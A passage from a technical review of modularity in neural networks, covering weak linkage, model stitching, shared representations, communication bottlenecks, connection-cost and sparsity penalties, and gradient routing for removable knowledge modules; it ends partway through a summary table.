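An engineer can add, delete or swap slots because they all share one format that the decoder can process. Parts of separately trained networks have no common format, so one usually cannot directly replace another. Biologists call connections that avoid this problem "weak linkage". Researchers can test how much the lack of weak linkage matters in neural networks by cutting trained networks apart and joining the pieces in new ways.

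### A simple signal for a complex response

Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, use weak linkage to explain how animals can evolve new traits with few genetic changes. In their definition, the signal acts on the response only through an intermediary, so the two don't have to fit each other chemically. The response can also be far more complex than the signal, because the responding process already contains everything needed to produce it. Usually the process inhibits itself, and the signal only lifts the inhibition. In strong linkage, the input has to be precise and informative, like a substrate that must fit its enzyme.

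In vertebrate embryos, for example, a small group of cells called the organizer causes nearby cells to form the central nervous system. It does this by secreting a few inhibitors, not by sending the detailed instructions biologists expected when Spemann and Mangold described it in 1924. The nearby cells produce a signal that stops them from forming nervous tissue, and the inhibitors block that signal. Evolution can therefore move or replace the trigger without redesigning the nervous system.

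Simple signals make it easy to form new connections, including wrong ones. Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, gives the example of proteins that switch genes on by recognizing a DNA sequence of only six letters. Such a sequence occurs by chance about once in 4,096 letters, so the genome contains hundreds of thousands of copies, and only a few of them regulate anything. Cells use energy and extra components to select the right ones. Kirschner describes this as a trade-off between making a system robust and making it changeable.

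Weak linkage is related to modularity but distinct from it. *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) lists the two separately among six features that make living systems flexible. A part could have a clear function of its own and still need complicated connections to everything around it.

### Why finely tuned parts do not fit

Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that neural networks are an extreme case of strong linkage. Each unit connects to hundreds or thousands of others through weights that training has tuned to one another. Even if an engineer could cut a useful part out of one network, it would not work in another.

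In their example, two networks each learn to detect an object with part A and to move towards it with part B. Suppose that in the first network A₁ outputs 1 and B₁ multiplies it by 6, while in the second A₂ outputs 2 and B₂ multiplies it by 3, so both networks return 6. But A₁ followed by B₂ gives 3, and A₂ followed by B₁ gives 12. The parts work in their original networks but not when swapped, because the two networks use different scales for the same signal.

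Erden and Faltings also object that in most attempts to build modules in, designers impose a rigid structure and every module remains monolithic inside. This fairly describes mixture-of-experts models, where engineers fix the number of experts and their wiring in advance and each expert is still a dense network.

They go further and argue, without proof, that structure can adapt and extend to every level of a system only if the basic learning mechanism generates it. Han and colleagues found partly separate groups of units in language models that no one had divided by subject. Weak linkage may even need some structure imposed from above. Parts are interchangeable only if they share a format, and engineers normally ensure this by setting a standard before anyone builds the parts.

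### Two systems that grow their own structure

Erden and Faltings illustrate their principles with two learning systems. The first, from *Directed Structural Adaptation to Overcome Statistical Conflicts and Enable Continual Learning* (2024), still uses gradient descent and finely tuned weights. It starts with only inputs and outputs and grows where different training examples push the same weight in opposite directions.

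Suppose the inputs x₀ and x₁ are each −1 or 1, and the output should be 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The weight from x₁ to the output should then be positive when x₀ is −1 and negative when x₀ is 1. Averaged over all examples, these demands cancel, so the gradient is zero even though the network gives wrong answers. The system replaces the connection with a new node that outputs

x₁ · (4/(1 + e^(−Kz)) − 1),

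where K is a constant and z is a weighted sum of other signals. At z = 0 the bracket equals 1, so the new node changes nothing at first. The system then connects x₀ to z, and training makes the weight negative. The bracket rises towards 3 when x₀ is −1 and falls towards −1 when x₀ is 1. In this way x₀ regulates the connection from x₁, much as one gene can regulate another.

In theory, growth continues until

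Cov(∏ₓ∈ₐ aₓ, ∂L/∂w) = 0 for every set A of available signals,

where aₓ is the activation of signal x and L is the loss on a single example. Under this condition, the direction in which an example pushes the weight is uncorrelated with every product of the available signals. Erden and Faltings suspect that this is a global optimum but have not proved it. In any case, the theorem concerns how well the network can fit its training data, not whether different functions end up in different parts.

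In tests on 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits, the system needed fewer than 20 nodes and 50 connections to tell two digits apart, while a fully connected network with 16 hidden units would have 3,296 connections. To learn several pairs in succession, the system builds a new network for each pair, along with a much larger set of connections that checks whether an image resembles those the network learned from. With one setting, accuracy fell from 92% after the first pair to 80% after the second and 67% after the third, partly because the system did not always detect that the task had changed. Keeping the networks separate prevents new tasks from overwriting old ones, but it also prevents the system from reusing parts of one network in another.

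The second system is the one meant to demonstrate weak linkage. It uses no gradients, and a connection is either present or absent. When something happens that the model cannot explain, it creates a unit that requires every input active at that moment. It then uses later observations to remove the unnecessary requirements. The table shows how a unit learns that Y occurs when X₀ is active and X₂ is not.

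| Active inputs | Y occurs? | Inputs the unit requires | Inputs that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀, X₁ | Yes | X₀, X₁ | – |
| X₀ | Yes | X₀ | – |
| X₀, X₂, X₃ | No | X₀ | X₂, X₃ |
| X₀, X₂ | No | X₀ | X₂ |

An observation that satisfies a unit will still satisfy it after a condition is dropped. *Agential AI for Integrated Continual Learning, Deliberative Behavior, and Comprehensible Models* (2025) uses this to prove that changes to a unit preserve its response to past observations, except when the unit acquires its blocking inputs, which happens only once. The theorem assumes that the unit keeps the same targets. It covers only single units, so whether the whole model retains what it has learned has to be tested experimentally.

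The main test was an artificial environment with two cells, each either empty or in one of seven states. Once the system had learned the environment, it reached its goal in about 7 steps, while random actions took 98. After learning other versions of the environment, it still performed as well as before on the earlier ones. The system was not compared with any other method.

A follow-up by Erden (2026), *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, applies the second system to handwritten digits that arrive one class at a time. The system reached 87% accuracy, up from about 50% for an earlier version, and retained old digits about as well as a neural network that keeps 80 old images to retrain on. This is an advance in continual learning, but the system receives each image as a hand-designed description of the digit's outline, so some of the structure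 is still imposed by the designer. Each unit also serves a single target, so classes cannot share units for features they have in common.

These experiments show that growing structure can protect old knowledge on small tasks. None of them takes a part from one trained system and uses it in another, so they leave open whether growing structure solves the problem of A₁ and B₂.

### Joining two trained networks

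Multiplying the output of A₁ by 2 before it reaches B₂ restores the correct answer of 6. Model stitching applies the same idea to real networks, where the signal is a vector and the correction is usually a matrix. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 and found that early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, a network for recognizing objects.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe it as follows. Let r be the early layers of one trained network, and A₍later₎ the later layers of another network A. Researchers freeze both and train only a simple layer s between them. The stitching penalty is

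minₛ L(A₍later₎(s(r(x)))) − L(A),

or how much worse the combination is than the original network A. In image networks, s is typically a linear map that treats every position in the image alike.

The penalty was at most 3 percentage points of error for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5 points when one network had learned from labels and the other had not. When Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network for the early layers, the penalty was high, especially when they joined the networks at a late layer. The linear map was therefore not simply learning the task by itself. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues also found, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), that a single linear map with a bias could match networks trained from different starting weights surprisingly well.

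This result supports half of the argument about strong linkage. The parts don't fit together directly, even if the two networks are identical except for the order of their units. But a linear map with relatively few weights can make them fit. A map between two layers with 512 channels each has about 262,000 weights, while the networks that Bansal and colleagues stitched have about 11 million. The symmetry of hidden layers also helps explain why linear maps work. If two networks have learned the same features, but the features are rotated in one of them, a linear map can undo the rotation.

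Bansal and colleagues improved a weaker network by stitching in early layers from one that was wider, or had been trained longer or on more data.

However, these experiments cut networks by depth, not by function. The early layers of an image classifier produce everything the later layers need for all classes. An engineer who can replace those early layers as a whole might still be unable to take out only the part that recognizes dogs.

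### Small mismatches that grow

Stitching is harder with large models trained on different data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small nonlinear network to join DINOv2, trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, trained on images and text. Both models have 24 layers. The task was to classify satellite images.

Training the connecting layer on the task alone worked badly when the join was early in the network. It worked better to train the layer first to make SigLIP2's final output match what it produces with its own early layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent when early layers of DINOv2 feed later layers of SigLIP2.

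| Join after layer | Task training only | First matching activations at the join | First matching the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1 | 33.1 | 51.7 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| 14 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| 22 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.8 |

For comparison, a linear classifier scored 46.7% on the output of DINOv2 and 53.5% on that of SigLIP2. Much of the difference between the training methods arises because later layers amplify small errors. Even when the activations at an early join matched those of SigLIP2 very closely, the final outputs could differ substantially. This sensitivity is what Erden and Faltings mean by strong linkage. The networks can be joined, but the join has to be precise in the directions to which the later layers are sensitive.

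The stitched models often did better than either model with a linear classifier. A trainable connecting layer can learn something about the task, so Mai and colleagues also inserted the same layer into each model on its own. The stitched models still did better than these, which suggests that they combined strengths of both models.

Stitching also has a practical use in systems that use two image encoders to answer questions about images. Mai and colleagues let the encoders share their early layers and kept some later layers separate. With 14 shared and 9 separate layers, the system got 84% of the benefit of a full second encoder while using 40% of the extra resources. With 22 shared layers and one separate layer, it got 45% of the benefit while using 4.3% of the extra resources.

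Stitching might also be used to combine networks trained on separate data sets, but *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) reports that this does not necessarily improve performance. It proposes instead averaging the stitched activations with the receiving network's original ones, so that the network keeps its own signal.

### What a successful stitch does not prove

Two networks can have a low stitching penalty even if they represent the world differently. Suppose the sending network sorts images into ten classes and gives each class its own activation vector. If these ten vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten vectors in the receiving layer. The map can therefore send each class to a vector that makes the later layers output the right class, even if those layers normally receive different vectors.

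Experiments support this. In *Model Stitching* (2023), a layer of one network stitched well to the corresponding layer of another network and to all earlier ones. The researchers had expected it to match only neighbouring layers. They attribute the result to the stitch needing to transfer only the class. According to Mai and colleagues' summary, Smith and colleagues similarly argue that successful stitching may mostly reflect how networks cluster their inputs.

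A stitch trained on the task can also produce activations that never occur in the receiving network during normal use. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), such stitches can perform well while failing basic checks, such as identifying which layers of two networks correspond. Training the stitch to match activations directly avoids this problem, but Mai and colleagues found that it can perform worse on the task.

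Two networks might also rely on different cues, such as shape and colour, and still stitch together. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that the stitch may even use cues that neither network used before. On ordinary images, standard stitching made networks that resist malicious changes to an image look similar to networks that don't, but a stricter version of the test revealed the difference.

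*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching two networks in terms of their kernel alignment, which is high when pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. This bound supports inferring that networks with similar representations will stitch well, but not the reverse.

An engineer who only wants a working system may not care why a stitch works, but the reason matters more if the combined network has to handle unfamiliar inputs. A map that transfers only the distinctions among ten classes discards all other information. A low stitching penalty on the original task is therefore weak evidence that the parts will still work together when the task changes.

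### A format that needs no adjustment

Each new pair of parts needs its own trained stitch. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to avoid this training in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They choose a set of example inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by the cosine of the angle between its activation vector and each anchor's.

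Suppose two anchors have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input has the vector (3, 4). Its cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. If a second network rotates all three vectors by 90 degrees and doubles their length, the cosines stay the same. A decoder trained on cosines can therefore work with either network. Moschella and colleagues combined encoders and decoders from separate training runs without further training, including some trained on text in different languages. With ordinary activation vectors, such combinations performed about as badly as guessing.

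The method depends on the networks differing mainly by a rotation and a change of scale. If the second network stretched only the first coordinate by a factor of two, the new input would have the vector (6, 4), and its cosines would be about 0.83 and 0.55. Cosines also discard the length of a vector, which can carry information. Both networks must use the same anchors, or corresponding ones such as a sentence and its translation, so the engineers have to agree on a standard in advance. This is closer to ordinary software engineering than to structure that develops on its own.

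Later work needs no anchors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates between the vectors that different models use to represent whole texts, without any text for which both vectors are known. The method learns maps into and out of a shared space, training them so that translated vectors are hard to distinguish from real ones and so that translating a vector there and back returns the original. The cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was as high as 0.92. This is strong evidence that some models arrange texts in similar ways. But these vectors are the final outputs of models designed to represent meaning, and the activations inside a network may be much less alike.

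### Images for a language model

Parts can sometimes fit together even if they were trained on different kinds of data. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image encoders to a language model trained only on text. They kept the encoders and the language model frozen and trained only a linear map, which turned an image encoder's output into vectors that the language model received in place of words. The language model could then describe images and answer questions about them.

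How well the linear map worked depended on how the encoder was trained. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, did best. With an encoder trained without language, visual properties still transferred, but the model named the wrong object more often. The linear map can re-express what an encoder represents, but it cannot add distinctions that the encoder did not make easy to read out.

This kind of connection is now common. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, first used a linear map, and its next version used a two-layer network. After first training only the connection, LLaVA's developers also adjust the language model, so the final performance does not show that a simple connection is enough.

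The language model and the image encoder are good candidates for modules because each has a known function and an engineer can replace one while keeping the other. But developers first trained them separately, so their success does not show how to find such a clean boundary inside either one.

### Restricting what parts can exchange

A stitch repairs a connection after training, but designers can also restrict the connection from the start, so that the parts have to learn to communicate through a simple signal. One way is to allow only a fixed set of messages. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) splits each message vector into segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a learned codebook that all parts share. With 8 segments and 512 entries, there are 512⁸ possible messages, so each carries at most 72 bits. An unrestricted vector of 256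 numbers with 16 bits each could carry 4,096 bits.

Rounding to the nearest entry also removes small errors. If the codebook for a single number contains 0, 1 and 2, a noisy signal of 1.1 arrives as exactly 1, so the error cannot grow in later layers as it did in the stitched image models. But a codebook doesn't by itself make A₁ and B₂ compatible. If A₁ uses the entry 1 for an object and B₂ was trained with 2 for the same object, the answer is still wrong. The parts must have learned the same code, usually by training together.

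Liu and colleagues added discrete messages to transformers, networks that pass messages along a graph, and recurrent independent mechanisms, whose modules compete for input. The networks generalized better to test conditions that differed from training. But rounding a message to a codebook entry has no useful derivative, so training must use an approximate gradient. Entries that the network rarely selects may also remain unused, as modules do in module collapse.

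Discrete codes can also make a language model easier to control. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained models to replace their hidden activations with sums of a few codebook entries. The models became modestly worse at their task, but the researchers could find entries associated with particular topics and activate them to steer the generated text.

Another way to restrict communication is to give all the modules one small shared memory. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) call this a workspace in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. At each step, it works as follows:

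1. The modules compete to write to a few memory vectors, and only the winners may change them.
2. The workspace sends its contents to every module.
3. Each module uses what it has received to update its own state.

All modules have to use a compatible format because they read and write the same memory. The workspace also reduces computation. If 100 modules each attended to all the others, every step would require about 10,000 comparisons. With a workspace of 8 vectors, reading and writing take about 1,600. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues found that the workspace often worked better than direct communication between pairs of modules on tasks such as answering questions about images and predicting the motion of objects. However, when several modules have useful information at the same time, any that do not get a place in the workspace have to wait.

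Neither design determines what the parts will do. In the two-digit task of Béna and Goodman, a one-bit channel would stop each group of units from passing on its whole digit, but the researchers would have to know in advance that one bit is enough. In a language model, nobody knows how much information two functions need to exchange. A channel that is too narrow makes the model less accurate, and one that is too wide can let the parts depend on each other's details again.

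Better settings may not fully remove the drop in accuracy. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2011), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, point out that the best solution to a fixed problem is often not modular, although modular systems can adapt faster when goals change. Training a network only to minimize its loss on one fixed task does not favor a simpler interface that reduces accuracy, even if that interface would later be useful to an engineer.

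## Penalties and gradient masks that encourage separation during training

Training on one fixed task does not reward separable parts, so researchers have tried varying the task, penalizing connections, or controlling which weights each training example can change.

### Goals that change but share subgoals

Simulated evolution tests a population of networks on a task and fills the next generation with randomly mutated copies of the better ones. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used goals that changed over time but had the same subgoals.

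A common test task uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side, on which certain patterns count as objects. One goal is to report whether both sides contain an object, and the other is whether at least one side does. Suppose a network has a detector for each side, with outputs l and r that are 1 for an object and 0 otherwise. A final unit that fires when l + r − 1.5 is positive meets the first goal, and changing the 1.5 to 0.5 meets the second. A network without separate detectors may have to change many weights to switch goals.

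A single linear unit shows how changing conditions can rule out solutions that mix inputs. Suppose y = w₁a + w₂b should equal a. As long as b always equals a, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 work. If b later always equals −a, the weights must satisfy w₁ − w₂ = 1. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 work in both periods, and with those weights the output doesn't depend on b.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports that changing goals had produced modular networks that adapted quickly, while constant goals had produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) analyses the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and suggests a mechanism for the faster evolution. But the method works only if the goals share subgoals and change often enough, so an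 engineer must already know a good deal about how the task divides to use it.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson kept the goal constant and added a penalty for connections, much as wiring in a brain uses energy and space and delays signals. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. It affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. The table compares networks that evolved with and without the penalty. The upper four rows describe 50 trials of 25,000 generations each, in which networks evolved to detect objects on both sides. For the last two rows, the researchers took networks that had mastered one goal and switched them to the other.

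| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

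Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of penalty and modularity to understand why the penalty helps. They found perfect networks throughout this range, so performance alone does not favour modular ones, but the perfect networks with the lowest penalty were modular. The penalty therefore favours modular networks among those that perform equally well, much as an L1 penalty favours a separated layer over its rotations. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

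The cost also made networks more modular on a task that cannot be divided, reporting whether any four pixels were on, though the effect was smaller than on the divisible task. Modular wiring is therefore not proof that a network has found real subtasks. Béna and Goodman's two groups likewise specialized only when very few links remained between them.

### Wire length under gradient descent

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the connection cost to gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and minimizes

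L + λ Σ d|w|,

where L is the task loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over all weights w, each multiplied by the length d of its connection. (Biases carry a similar penalty.) The length is d = A·Δx + y, where Δx is the sideways distance between two units and y the distance between their layers. If A is zero, every connection in the network has the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection straight to the next layer has length 0.1, while one that also crosses half the layer's width has length 1.1. The same weight then costs eleven times as much.

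Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections because it changes weights gradually and cannot move a unit to a better position. So every 200 steps or so, the method checks whether swapping two units in the same layer would shorten the connections. Both units keep all their weights when swapped, so the network's output stays the same.

In one test, a network with four inputs had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. In another test, accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On two other sets of formulas, the loss rose by factors of about 8 and 11 but remained small.

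Parts that look separate do not always have separate functions. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three parallel parts, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to a majority vote, since all three parts contribute to the same function.

*Growing Brains* (2023), a later study, applied the penalty to recurrent networks. It arranged the hidden units in a 20 × 20 grid, trained the networks on 20 simple cognitive tasks, and found that modular wiring and modular function emerged together.

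Other penalties encourage clustering directly. Filan and colleagues, who had measured clustering in ordinary networks, also tried two ways to increase it in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They penalized weak clustering during training, and they started training from weights that were already clustered. Both methods made simple layered networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues (2025) used a loss that discourages interaction between clusters. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), this loss shrank the parts of the network needed for a task but did not make the clusters more specialized by task.

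### Compact subnetworks for five tasks

A plain L1 penalty, with no distances or clusters, can also make weights specialize. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to take two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each at its own output units.

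To find out which tasks a weight serves, they set it to zero and measured how much each output changed. For each task, they kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix with the largest effects, leaving out weights with practically no effect. They then worked out how each weight's total effect divides among the tasks. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares, the weight's score is

(Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

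A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one task, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. The modularity score M of a matrix is the average of its weights' scores, with influential weights counting more.

Without a penalty, the median M in the deepest hidden block was 0.277 at the end of training. It was 0.481 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.883 with one five times as strong. A weight would score about 0.88 if 95% of its effect were on one task and the rest were spread evenly over the other four. Doubling the strong penalty did not raise the median further. The first block stayed weakly specialized throughout, so the tasks continued to share computation in the early layers.

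At the same nominal strength, an L2 penalty left larger subnetworks than an L1 penalty did. The L2 subnetworks also performed their own tasks less accurately and were less specialized in the deeper layers. This fits the earlier argument that an L2 penalty does not distinguish a separated layer from a rotated one. Shi, Ouyang and Qian attribute the difference to sparsity, because L1 can set weights to exactly zero while L2 mostly shrinks them. They prove, for a linear approximation, that an L1 penalty recovers the right weights if the features are distinct enough and the signal is strong enough. The proof does not cover the training of the nonlinear network.

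They also connected the subnetworks in new ways without retraining. To find a(a + b), they computed a + b with the addition subnetwork, rounded its outputs to binary digits, and fed the result into the multiplication subnetwork together with a. Another arrangement computed a² and ab separately and then added them. With strong penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network was when it computed a(a + b) directly.

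This demonstrates reuse under favourable conditions, because all the subnetworks take and produce binary numbers in the same format, and each runs from the input to the output of the original network. Joining them is more like chaining calculators than moving a part between hidden layers. Recombination also worked without a penalty, although the subnetworks were much larger.

The high M also overstates how separate the tasks are. When the researchers kept only one task's subnetwork, it still partly performed the others. In an experiment that gave one task extra weight in the loss, a subnetwork's relative accuracy on its own task was only 16 to 19 percentage points above its average on the other tasks, even in the two best conditions. Accuracy is the share of correct binary digits, so guessing gets many of them right and the difference can never be very large. As with EMO's experts, keeping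 one subnetwork tests only whether it is sufficient for a task, not whether an engineer could delete addition and leave multiplication intact.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

An L1 penalty leaves it to training how many weights to remove. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, fixed the number in advance. Working at OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code with the following procedure:

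1. Update all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed fraction of weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, lowering the fraction gradually from 100% to its final value.

If a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and may keep half of them, it keeps 0.9 and −0.6, the two largest in magnitude. The others are set to zero but still receive gradients, so one can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Activations were also limited, and about one in four could be nonzero.

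Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. At equal task performance, circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

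Another circuit, for closing nested lists, measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the circuit than good performance on the task used to find it.

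Small circuits can still overlap with other functions. The main components for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that concepts, especially in more complex tasks, are often spread over several nodes that also do other work. So although these circuits are easier to trace than those of dense models, removing them could disrupt other functions.

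Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at the same size makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

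They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated this change into the dense one, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

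A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It tested Gao and colleagues' coding model and a sparse model trained on simple stories, with dense models for comparison. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

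### Sending updates to chosen weights

With a penalty, engineers wait to see where functions end up. Gradient routing lets them choose the place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach a mask to each training example that determines which parts of the network can learn from it. For a layer with activations h and a mask m of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

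m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h),

where stop(h) has the same value as h but a derivative of zero. The two terms add up to h, so the network's prediction doesn't change. During backpropagation, however, the error signal passes only through units whose mask is 1. If the mask for a text about viruses is (1, 0), both units help to predict the text, but only the weights leading into the first unit learn from it.

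In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and applied an L1 penalty to the numbers. A new decoder trained only on the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for all the others. This separation does not happen automatically, since a network trained on only five of the digits can reconstruct the other five well.

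For language models, the researchers added units to some layers, routed selected words to them, and deleted the units after training. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to model those about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of that ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training. Routing also worsened performance on the remaining stories, and the effect grew with the amount of routed data.

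Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption. Once the chosen units have learned something useful from labelled examples, they also help to predict similar unlabelled ones, which reduces the error on those examples. Training then puts less pressure on other units to learn the same thing. In a 303-million-parameter model, when only the word "California" was routed to one dimension, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. Absorption resembles the race between pathways that Saxe and colleagues described.

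The result was less clean in the largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary educational texts, so the deletion was not selective. A difference appeared only after brief retraining on ordinary text. When the researchers then tried to restore the virology ability with two examples, the loss remained above its original value by 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on ordinary text.

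### Masks on the weights themselves

A mask on activations has a gap, because weights that read from the blocked units can still learn from the example. It also alters the error signals that reach earlier layers. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculate all gradients normally and then set those for protected weights to zero. They reserve some units and attention heads for one subject and treat the data in three ways:

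| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Predicting other texts without the reserved weights prepares the network for their removal. After training, an engineer sets them to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward units in each layer for biology, and then removed its knowledge of biology. At any level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. It needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to recover the ability, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with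 a standard method meant to make a finished model forget needed only 50. The team's own method reduced general performance about as much as cutting training computation by 5 to 6% would.

They also measured how much leaks into the other weights when labels are missing. They trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was as good at Spanish after the removal as an ordinary model would become from seeing 0.7% of that unlabelled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

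### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. They add a small feedforward module for each subject to every layer, next to a large core that is always active. On virology text, for example, both the core and the virology module are active. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only with a probability that the engineer chooses. On general text, a random module is sometimes active too, so that the core learns to work with and without the modules. Labels determine which module is active, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses a learned router.

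The paper measures what a model can do by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A fraction of 0.6 means that the model predicts a text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a test on children's stories, the fraction was 0.95 for topics whose modules were active, 0.94 for the core topics, and 0.61 for one topic whose module was switched off. For models trained separately without the unwanted topics, the corresponding fractions were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.65. The fraction for a removed topic stays well above zero because general knowledge of language helps with any text.

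Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It performed nearly as well as five separate models, each trained on a different selection of subjects, using a fifth of the computation. Keeping all modules active at once did not harm performance on the individual subjects. Since each module can be removed while the others keep working, the result is close to a double dissociation between subjects, measured by loss instead of accuracy.

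When every text had a label, a simpler method did about as well. It trains the core without the four subjects, freezes it, and then adds a small set of weights for each subject. Training everything together did better when half the data had no labels. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the simpler method and separate models, which had to treat unlabelled text as general text.

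In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between retained and removed subjects grew with model size. But the attempts to restore a removed subject used only about half a million tokens, and an attacker could use more. The researchers also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Knowledge, scale and cost

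The methods differ in how much an engineer must know before training, how large a network they have worked on, and how much they reduce performance.

| Method | Needed in advance | Largest test described | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goals | Goals with shared subgoals | Small evolved networks | Evolution was faster |
| Evolved connection cost | No subtasks | Small evolved networks | None on the retina task |
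| Wire-length penalty | No subtasks | Small classifiers and transformers | 0.5 points on digits, up to 11 times the loss on formulas |
| L1 penalty on several tasks | Separate tasks and outputs | About 195,000 weights | – |
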